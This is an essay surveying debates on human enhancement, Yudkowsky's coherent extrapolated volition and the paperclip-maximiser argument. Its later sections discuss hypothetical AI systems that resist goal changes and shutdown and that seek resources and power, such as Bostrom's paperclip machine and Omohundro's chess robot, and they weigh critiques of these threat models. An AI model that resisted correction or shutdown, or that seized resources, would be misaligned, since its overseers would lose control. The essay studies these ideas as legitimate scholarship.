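*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replied that dignity can mean either a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect or an excellence that people possess to different degrees, and that posthumans could have both. Western societies extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to people who were not white without taking it from anyone else. Peace does not require equal abilities either. Bostrom points out that the tallest 90% of the population could enslave the shortest 10% but do not. The philosopher Allen Buchanan added in 2009 that a person's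 moral status may depend on reaching a threshold, so that someone far above it has no higher status than someone who just reaches it. He thought the enhanced were more likely to believe wrongly that they had a higher status, and act on that belief, than to actually have one.

Bostrom's history is reassuring about whether people would recognise posthumans, but Fukuyama mainly feared that posthumans would not recognise people. Bostrom treats beings powerful enough to take over the planet as a special case and says their creators must make sure they have humane inclinations. Kurzweil's millionfold increase in intelligence seems likely to produce such beings.

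Fukuyama also argued that good traits are bound up with bad ones, so changing one trait would change others unpredictably. In his view, people could not defend themselves without aggression and would never feel love without jealousy. Buchanan replied that not every part of an organism depends on every other, and that evolution often alters one part without ruining the rest. Researchers would have to find out case by case which traits are linked. The possible link between jealousy and love is a good reason for caution about changing jealousy, but it does not justify assuming that changes to memory would be harmful.

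### Designed children and given talents

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that a child can come to dispute her upbringing, but not a genetic programme that her parents chose before she existed. Knowing that she had been designed might stop her from seeing herself as the sole author of her life, and it would damage the equality between her and the people who designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would agree.

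Bostrom replies that chosen genes leave a child as much choice as random ones, and that some, such as genes for better health, could leave her more. This is right about her options but does not fully answer Habermas, who was worried about a relationship between people. Parents who paid for musical ability may expect her to practise, whereas genes assigned by chance reflect nobody's plans. Parents whose children were not designed also have such plans, though, so the danger may lie in the expectations more than in the genes. Whether merely knowing that she was designed would harm a child is a question of psychology, and Habermas claimed only that nobody could rule it out.

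The political philosopher Michael Sandel objected to the attitude behind enhancement, which he saw as a drive to master everything. He thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", accepting children as gifts whose qualities they did not choose. He thought the drive for mastery would erode humility and burden people with responsibility for traits that used to be a matter of luck. It could also weaken solidarity. Successful people who see their talents as partly unearned have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky, and Sandel feared that this reason would fade if people came to see talent as an achievement.

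Buchanan answered that wanting to improve something is different from wanting to master everything. Parents who want to reduce their child's risk of dementia can still welcome whoever she turns out to be, and most of life would remain beyond their control. Sandel's point about solidarity is stronger, because it concerns how many individually reasonable choices together affect a society. But it depends on people believing that they control their talents, and a child whose parents bought her a good memory has no more earned it than a child who inherited one.

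### The reversal test

Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord suspected that many objections to enhancement come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In one of their examples, Californian electricity customers with either reliable or unreliable service chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the reliable group chose the service they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper service that the other group had. In the unreliable group, 58.3% also preferred to keep their existing service.

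Bostrom and Ord devised a way to detect this bias:

1. Take a quantity that a proposal would change, such as average intelligence, and suppose a critic thinks that raising it would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the critic whether lowering it would be good.
3. If the critic thinks that would be bad too, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If the critic has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

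The reasoning is that a quantity that can take many values has few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to its own position. It worried about much longer lives and would not wish for shorter ones, but denied that the present lifespan was ideal.

A critic can answer the challenge in several ways. Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The disruption may outweigh the benefit, as it would if everyone became four inches taller, because buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height. The risks may outweigh the likely gains, or the change may do nothing for people who already exist. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these replies works for intelligence, and they devised a second test to cover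 all four. Suppose a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison disappears, which is about to make everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. If the extra intelligence is good then, it is hard to see why the therapy would have been bad had there never been any poison.

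Clarke (2016) argues that the burden of proof can be met in another way, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. One possible answer draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended conservatism by arguing that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who cherishes present humanity in this way can reject changes in both directions without bias. Also, if people have built their surroundings around a quantity's present value, it is less of a coincidence than the test assumes for that value to be the best one. Careers, marriages and pensions all fit current lifespans, which may be why lives of 200 years look worse than they would once people had adapted.

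The test applies only to consequences, so it doesn't settle whether parents are entitled to design a child. Bostrom and Ord admit that Sandel may pass it anyway, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children.

### Enhancement beyond the human range

Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. More intelligence might improve life up to some point and worsen it beyond that, and a large change is more likely to cross that point than a small one. Kurzweil's merger is a very large change, so the test is of little help in judging it.

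Agar's main objection is to changes of this size. He accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which takes important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He thinks some experiences are valuable to one kind of being but not to another, and that humans can reasonably care about those valuable to humans. Chess offers some support for this view, since engines beat every champion but audiences still follow championships between people, whose efforts and mistakes they can understand. A radically enhanced person might lose interest in her friends, her work and the achievements she was once proud of. Even if she were perfectly happy, her earlier self could have had good reason to refuse the enhancement.

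Bostrom and Ord compare radical enhancement to growing up. Children change enormously and lose interest in their toys, but nobody thinks they should therefore stay children. The comparison shows that losing old values is not always a tragedy. But adults can tell a child from experience that adulthood is worth having, while nobody has lived a posthuman life and can say the same of it. Agar's position is also open to objection, since by his reasoning the *Australopithecus* tribe could properly have turned down human intelligence. He could accept that, because he does not claim that human life is best from every point of view.

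### Morality evolved for small groups

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who favour enhancement, agree with its critics that present human nature is a source of danger. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that moral psychology evolved when people lived in small groups with simple tools. People care most about family, friends and the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and their sympathy barely grows with the number of victims. None of this mattered much when one person could injure only a few others.

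Modern technology lets a small group kill millions, and it lets large populations damage the climate through acts that each seem harmless. Persson and Savulescu add that it is generally easier to do great harm than equally great good, so making people cleverer without making them more moral could be disastrous. They think moral education has worked too slowly and recommend research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

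The early evidence on drugs is discouraging. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported experiments in 2010 in which men who inhaled the hormone oxytocin favoured their own group more and were more willing to defend it against a rival. Persson and Savulescu want to overcome this kind of narrow loyalty. In the same year, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that an antidepressant made people more reluctant to harm others, but also less willing to reject unfair offers. A drug with these effects may be good for reducing one person's aggression, but it could help a tyrant if it made a whole population slower to resist injustice.

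The philosopher John Harris objected that moral enhancement of this kind threatens the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has less value. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone with stronger sympathy is no less free than a person who is naturally kind. This seems correct for mild changes, but not for a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible. Buchanan and Russell Powell questioned the evolutionary premise. People abolished slavery in law and began to protect animals without any change in their biology, which suggests that evolved morality is flexible and that institutions can widen it. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut ozone-depleting chemicals, mostly for the benefit of strangers and later generations. But substitutes were fairly cheap and there were few producers, and the same governments have done much worse on climate change.

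Moral enhancement would also be hard to start, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer, and a government that imposed it would be acting on the same unimproved motives. But if Persson and Savulescu are even partly right, Kurzweil's timetable is dangerous, because it has human intelligence multiplying within about twenty years and includes no step to make people kinder.

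## Yudkowsky's plan to extrapolate what humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and were closer to their own ideals, and act on those wishes where enough of them agreed. This plan does not begin by changing anyone, whereas Persson and Savulescu would begin by changing people's motives. He wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to say what a superintelligence should do if its designers ever learn to control its goals.

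The plan is normative, but it describes a procedure for choosing a future rather than a particular future. Yudkowsky distrusted short lists of moral principles because he thought people have hundreds of drives. A machine that served only ten of them might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty.

### The two boxes and the definition

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and decides to take it, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his *volition*. A friend who knew where the diamond was would not be helping Fred by handing him A.

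The step from decision to volition is tiny here. Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want in the code of a superintelligence. Fred would need years of teaching to form a view, and his view might depend on how those years went. But some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

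*Extrapolated volition* is what a person would want with more knowledge, more thought and more of the character they wish they had. To find it, the machine makes four changes to its model of each person:

- *Knew more.* Fred would ask for box B if he knew what was in it.
- *Thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky stretches this phrase to cover thinking better as well.
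- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.
- *Had grown up farther together.* People form their views in company, so the machine has to model how they would influence one another, and not how each would develop alone in a padded cell.

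The *coherent* part is whatever these extrapolated people agree on. Where humanity's course depends on choices it has not yet made, the machine should leave those choices open. People's volitions also determine which of their desires count, and can replace the whole procedure. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point, not a permanent government.

The murder example is easier than it should be, because Yudkowsky gives Fred a moral belief that condemns his hatred. If Fred instead believed in blood feuds and was ashamed of not hating Steve's family enough, making him more the person he wished he were would strengthen his wish to kill. This clause improves people by their own standards, so it makes them kinder only if those standards include kindness.

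### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far the machine can rely on an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to him as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance volition, need long education and argument before agreeing with a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

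Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but if influence were the number of people multiplied by the weight of each person's wish, each wish in the minority would have to weigh six times as much as each wish in the majority. If muddle halved the weight of the majority's wishes, the minority's would need to be only three times as strong.

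Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the plan, argues that vegans would not need to seize control of the machine to protect animals. In a world of plenty, few people would have a strong wish to hurt animals, so a small group that cared a great deal could prevent it. But weighing wishes by their strength would also help a small group that could not bear other people's religion. Strong feelings are no evidence of good judgement, and it is hard to say what would make one person's wish six times as strong as another's.

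Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to prevent things much more readily than it brought them about. Suppose people's unimaginably distant future selves are 80% likely to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive can understand. If filling the world with cheesecake would benefit those future selves by 100 units and harm present people by 20, an ordinary calculation would give it a positive expected value (0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60). Yudkowsky would not accept this as a reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, though it probably would be a reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have.

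Yudkowsky reasons that a ban rules out a narrow slice of the possible futures, while steering towards one future gives up nearly all the others. Nobody can check a long-distance extrapolation, so a positive instruction should lose force with distance much faster than a warning. The rule works well for cheesecake, where a mistaken ban would do little harm, but a mistaken ban on a vaccine could kill millions. It can also be unclear whether a measure counts as a ban or as steering, since "do not let anyone die of old age" is a prohibition that would change almost everything about human life.

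Within two days, Yudkowsky decided that these rules probably belonged in the world people might later choose, not in the initial procedure. He feared that if changing the procedure required so much agreement, humanity might never be able to correct the programmers' mistakes. That worry is sensible, but his solution may leave the most important decision less protected than trivial ones.

### If people's wishes do not agree

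The plan assumes that people share much of their psychology, that their wishes would partly converge, and that a person's idealised wishes would still be that person's own. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and he forbade programmers to force an answer. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, the machine would have to call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down safely.

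Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts at defining what humanity "wants". Choosing among three gives the programmers about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. They might also appoint a tolerant "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and either approve it or stop the machine.

The machine could act even if people agreed on only a few things. In Arbital's example, if people agree that they don't want to die but disagree about pizza toppings, the machine should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings. If it found no agreement even about staying alive, Yudkowsky would suspect that volition had been defined incorrectly.

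Extrapolation could also produce a coherent but cruel result, which is a harder case. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people might care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% could then agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or vote to exclude the 20%. He called this a real possibility but refused to write a bill of rights into the initial code, because he thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world. The programmers could still switch the machine off before the final decision to let it run.

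Yudkowsky had two main reasons to hope for something better. Many disagreements come from mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, which the extrapolation would remove. He also thought that kindness adds up while hatred cancels out. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the light in a laser. However, hatred cancels out only when it is mutual. Rivals can also hate the same group, as when England, France and Spain, which fought one another for centuries, each expelled their Jews.

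### The psychological unity of humankind

Yudkowsky argued for a shared human psychology in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Complex organs and mental abilities depend on many genes working together, and a gene that helps only in combination with others brings little benefit until the others are common. If an ability needs six genes and each is present in 10% of the population, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six. Natural selection can hardly favour an ability that almost nobody has, and sexual reproduction would break up the rare combination in the next generation.

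He concluded that complex adaptations must be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Similarly, he thought Einstein's brain must have had almost the same design as anyone else's. He made an exception for differences between the sexes, since neither sex can drive out the other.

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides had already made this argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They distinguished *innate* psychology, the evolved mechanisms they believed everyone shares, from *manifest* psychology, the traits and behaviour these mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. In their view, most inherited differences in personality are minor variations within the common design or by-products of selection for other traits, such as resistance to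 parasites.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that selection can preserve variety, because some traits are useful only while they are rare. For example, male ruffs, a species of wading bird, come in three types with different plumage and mating behaviour. In 2016, two teams of geneticists traced these types to a flipped stretch of chromosome, which keeps a large set of genes together when the birds reproduce. Complex differences can therefore exist within one sex, although nobody has found anything comparable behind human personality. The argument from recombination probably still establishes that people share most of their mental machinery.

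People can share the same machinery and still have very different values. Tooby and Cosmides mention that diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, so two ants with the same genes and developmental programme can spend their lives doing completely different things. Yudkowsky observes that people in every known culture tell stories, though the stories differ. To work out what people want, a machine would need information about the stories as well as the habit of telling them.

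### How much moral views vary

In 2010, the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan warned that their field had based its account of human nature on an unusual group, which they called WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. According to one survey they cited, 96% of the people studied in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, which had 12% of the world's population. They found that this group was often extreme compared with other populations, even in how strongly people experienced some visual illusions.

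Henrich and other colleagues had tested ideas of fairness in fifteen small-scale societies with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected a low offer. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, people sometimes rejected offers of more than half the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

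These players knew the rules and the stakes, so correcting their factual beliefs would probably not remove the differences, but having "grown up farther together" might. Average offers were higher in societies with more market trade, and people who grew up together in a market economy could come to agree on equal shares. But those who grew up in a gift economy might agree on something else, and the phrase does not specify which upbringing the machine should model.

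The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, covered far more people. Visitors to a website chose who should die when a driverless car's brakes failed, for example an old man or a child. They made about 40 million choices in 233 countries and territories. Overall they preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by respondents' answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included many Asian and Islamic countries than in one made up largely of Latin American countries.

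The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men with internet access, so they do not represent their countries well. The results still partly support both sides, because people in most places leaned the same way but differed in how strongly, and strength affects the outcome in Yudkowsky's scheme. Neither experiment can show what people would think after centuries of reflection, but they make it unsafe to treat an intuition common among educated Westerners as a sign of what humanity wants. Yudkowsky thought the wish to be a better person looked culturally universal, but he admitted this was only his intuition and called it worthless as reasoning.

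### How much people expect to change

Values also change within a lifetime, by more than people expect. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one, over 7,000 adults rated how important ten values, such as success and security, were to them. Some then estimated how they would have rated them ten years earlier, and others predicted how they would rate them ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. In another study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

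The remembered changes could be exaggerated. The researchers checked this for personality against a survey that had tested one group of Americans twice, about ten years apart, and memory seemed fairly accurate, but they had no such check for values. If the finding holds, it supports Yudkowsky's refusal to fix the values people have now. It also makes his safeguards harder to use, because people would often fail to recognise a correct extrapolation of themselves. Yudkowsky expected this problem. He wrote that an American of 1800 would have found much to hate in the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage. A Last Judge horrified by the machine's results could not be sure whether they were monstrous or just ahead of their time.

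### Whether the route changes the destination

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that there is a single idealised self to consult. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Fred's case could be settled by the fact that the diamond was in box B. But if the altruist's values are whatever her idealised self would hold, no further fact can settle whether the self who has read the novel or the self who hasn't is right.

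The order of her experiences could also matter. She might resist the novel if she had first spent a year nursing the sick, and despise nursing if she had read the novel first. Eventually giving her every experience would not remove the problem, because each one changes how she responds to the next. She may also be torn between methods of reflection, so she cannot just choose her favourite. Asking which method her idealised self would choose does not help, because she would already need to know how to idealise herself.

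Yudkowsky had seen this circularity. He proposed starting with a person's current judgement, adding knowledge and thought, and asking the improved person how to continue, while keeping track of the growing distance from the original person. He accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and did not mind as long as each was a good world to live in. But someone has to judge which worlds are good, and the procedure was supposed to supply that judgement. Carlsmith grants that a person's possible selves might still agree about a good deal; few of them, for example, would want to eat bricks. He concludes that people cannot rely on a hypothetical self to determine their values and must partly create them as they go.

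### Whether reflection leads to agreement

The philosopher William MacAskill took up the question for humanity as a whole in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. In one of the essays, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. A surprising number of early readers thought that even a world dictator might well do so, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are much more doubtful.

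People today largely agree on the value of health and wealth, but this is partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want would both favour curing malaria. With far greater powers, the first might want to put everybody into undifferentiated bliss, which the second could consider nearly worthless. Some agreement also comes from pressure. After a long campaign by the US government against polygamy, the president of the Mormon church reported a divine revelation in 1890 and the church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

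Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and compare them to walkers who have just left the same spot. If two walkers' directions differ by ten degrees, they are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison shows how present agreement could be misleading, but it depends on the walkers keeping to different courses. If they were all following streams down into one valley, they would meet however far apart they began. The two sides disagree about whether moral views would converge in this way.

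The spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery might suggest that it does. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that modern people naturally approve of the values that shaped them, and that liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars or because they suited industrial economies. Oppressed groups also won many of these changes by protesting and organising. Chickens, which people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, cannot do that, and designers might even make digital minds that never complain.

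Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic and run billions of simulated reflections for each person. People might still disagree, since they could start from different values and choose different ways to reflect. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that *Better Futures* assumes without argument that people would reach correct moral views through reflection. If people learn morality mainly by living with those they might harm, a failure to agree after solitary thought would be weaker evidence against moral convergence.

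This pessimism weakens Yudkowsky's plan less than it seems to. Moorhouse and MacAskill are concerned with futures that achieve most of their potential value, and they think small moral disagreements could be enough to prevent such futures. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from the machine, such as protection from extinction, and would decide the rest themselves. The evidence on variation is compatible with wide agreement on that kind of aid, but it gives far less support to a machine that acts on a detailed common vision of the good.

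For the larger aim, Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement together with trade between people who want different things. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. He now estimates 5% to 10%.

Bargaining has its own dangers. One proposal gives every party an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For the other 99%, failed talks would be worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% everything in return for a promise not to create the hell. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting this flaw. He wrote that anyone who might overlook it, possibly including himself,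 was not reliably smart enough to carry out his plan.

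## The paperclip maximiser and the charge of anthropomorphism

Yudkowsky's plan is meant for designers who can set a superintelligence's goals and want to set them well. The best-known story about such designers getting the goals wrong comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a well-meaning team of programmers whose mistake leaves their machine with the single aim of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its aim. It is dangerous to people even though it doesn't hate them, because they could interfere with the factories and their bodies are raw material.

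The goal of making paperclips is deliberately silly. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, it makes a good illustration because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The story is about whether great intelligence alone would keep a machine from pursuing something worthless. It assumes very little about human nature, only that clever people can make a bad mistake, but a great deal about other minds.

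### The space of possible minds

In 1984, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published a paper called "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". As the science writer Philip Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He pictured a space with many divisions and extremes, with room for infants, chimpanzees, mice, bacteria and computers. He proposed describing each kind of mind by what it can and can't do, including things it does internally, such as recognising a face.

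*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the same picture of a space of possible minds to argue that people overestimate how much human minds differ. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in this space because their brains had the same layers, kinds of neuron and chemistry. They seem vastly different only because people are used to comparing humans with one another. An alien would have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

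This shows that minds could be very unlike human ones, but not that engineers will build such minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many. There are also infinitely many whole numbers, yet most people asked to pick one will choose a small one. Developers don't pick minds at random. They want products that people can use, and they now train many of them on human writing. Sloman's paper classifies abilities, so it leaves open whether every set of abilities could be combined with every goal.

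### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* fills that gap. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A program that finds the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route away from a bank robbery, and improving its performance at the first task does not prevent it from doing the second.

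Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent and still pursue paperclips, against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would notice that they are pointless. He uses a character invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom adds that even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to fully understand them.

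The thesis is easy to accept partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. A machine that could plan, but not judge which ends are worth having, could still build the factories. A critic may reasonably include such judgement in the definition of intelligence, but this would not make the machine less dangerous. Bostrom also allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would not remain intelligent for long.

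Orthogonality is a claim about which goals are possible, so it doesn't establish how likely a goal like paperclips is. Bostrom separately argued that a machine that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. In 2012 that was plausible, because many people expected programmers to write out a machine's goal explicitly, and "count the grains" is much shorter than a description of what people care about. His argument is less obvious for systems that learn from billions of pages in which people discuss what they care about.

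### Why almost any goal could lead to taking resources

The third step came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who asked what harm could come from a robot built only to play chess (Omohundro, 2008). If someone unplugs the robot, it will play no more chess, so a capable enough robot has a reason to prevent this even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an article on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors.

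Bostrom called the general claim *instrumental convergence*. Some things help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to seek them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for these because it suggests an inner urge, whereas most people file tax returns for good reasons without having a drive to do so.

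A small calculation shows why the claim is attractive. Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets the machine choose among nine others. An observer who knows nothing about its goal might treat all ten outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. The chance that the machine must stay on to reach its favourite is then 9 in 10. If staying on makes *n* outcomes available, the chance is *n*/(*n* + 1).

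But the 90% measures the observer's ignorance. If the designers have made the machine prefer being off whenever they ask, the figure no longer applies. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), models ignorance in a similar way, using randomly generated preferences that favour no outcome in advance. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing the goal. For instance, whether a newspaper or a steelworks gives its owner more power depends on what the owner wants to do. The claim is more predictive when absolute power is within reach, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers most.

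In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks the leading arguments fail to establish the third. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that a prediction that machines will resist being switched off needs an account of how they weigh conflicting goals.

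Thorstad's bank example is itself an analogy with a human being, and the paperclip machine differs from a human in the relevant way, because it values nothing but paperclips. So the example doesn't refute the story, but it does show that the story depends on a machine with almost no competing concerns. A slightly wrong goal isn't enough, such as that of the system in Thorstad's own example, which cares a little too much about people drinking green tea.

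Whether the value of the goal has a ceiling also matters. Suppose a machine counts each paperclip as worth 1 and the end of human control as a loss of 1,000,000. If it needs control to make a billion paperclips, taking control gains it 999,000,000, and its concern for people makes no practical difference. If paperclips stop adding value once their total worth reaches 500,000, taking control for their sake is never worthwhile. A ceiling would not be enough if the machine had no concern for people at all. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on acquiring resources to recheck the count, because each check slightly raises its confidence and uses up nothing it cares about. Even a faint dislike of harming people would eventually outweigh the gain from another check.

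### What happened to the beetles

People can also misjudge an inhuman process by expecting it to produce the solution they would choose themselves. In 1962, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. Groups that bred too fast would starve, leaving more restrained groups to survive and spread. Critics replied that this *group selection* would usually be too weak, because any animal that bred freely within a restrained group would leave more descendants, and its descendants would eventually take over.

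The biologist Michael Wade tested what group selection would do if an experimenter made it strong. In work published in 1976, he kept red flour beetles in small separate populations, started each with 16 adults, and counted the adults after 37 days. Each treatment had 48 populations. In one treatment he used the populations with the fewest adults to found the next round, and in another he used those with the most. In a control treatment, each population supplied the founders of its own successor, so selection acted only on individuals.

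The groups responded within three or four rounds, and the populations Wade had selected for small size ended up far smaller than those he had selected for large size. He traced part of the difference to cannibalism, with beetles in the small populations eating more of the eggs and young. The number of adults can fall because fewer beetles are born or because fewer survive to grow up, and his procedure did not favour the first over the second.

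Yudkowsky later used the beetles as a warning. In his account, biologists who expected restraint had picked the solution that seemed fitting to them and assumed that evolution would arrive at it too. The experiment's results were more mixed than this account suggests. Wade also found changes in fertility, body weight and development time, and cannibalism was common in flour beetles before he began. Wade's results also partly supported group selection, by showing that it can work quickly when someone enforces it.

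The biologists' mistake was to list the possible solutions in the order that appealed to people, which they did without crediting evolution with feelings. Readers can make the same mistake with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible. The machine gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Someone who hears the instruction silently adds "without hurting anyone", and the story assumes that the machine does not. The comparison with flour beetles can't settle whether a machine would act on its users' preferences. The beetles had no information about what Wade wanted, whereas a machine trained on human writing has a great deal of information about what its users want.

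### Each side accuses the other

People who worry about paperclip machines often say that their critics are projecting human traits onto machines. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is the pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and did not consider whether a giant insect would. Bostrom thinks it is a similar error to expect a superintelligence to acquire the values that people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, kindness or a lack of greed.

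The psychologist Steven Pinker directs the accusation at those who warn of AI takeover. In a 2015 essay for Edge, he wrote that their stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He observed that plenty of intelligent people, many of them women, solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. In a 2018 interview with Quillette, he also called "general AI" a sloppy extrapolation from differences between individual humans. He argued that intelligence depends on particular goals and knowledge.

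Pinker and Bostrom agree on more than this exchange suggests. If dominance is a trait separate from intelligence, then intelligence and motives can vary independently, which is the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's criticism works well against any author whose machine is ambitious or envious, but it does not apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged only because it could not then play chess. It is still disputed whether machines will pursue any goal persistently enough for such reasoning to apply.

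In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argues that the trait projected onto AI is capitalism. He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up destroying civilisation to grow more of them. Chiang thinks technology billionaires find this believable because their own companies pursue growth in the same way, whatever the damage.

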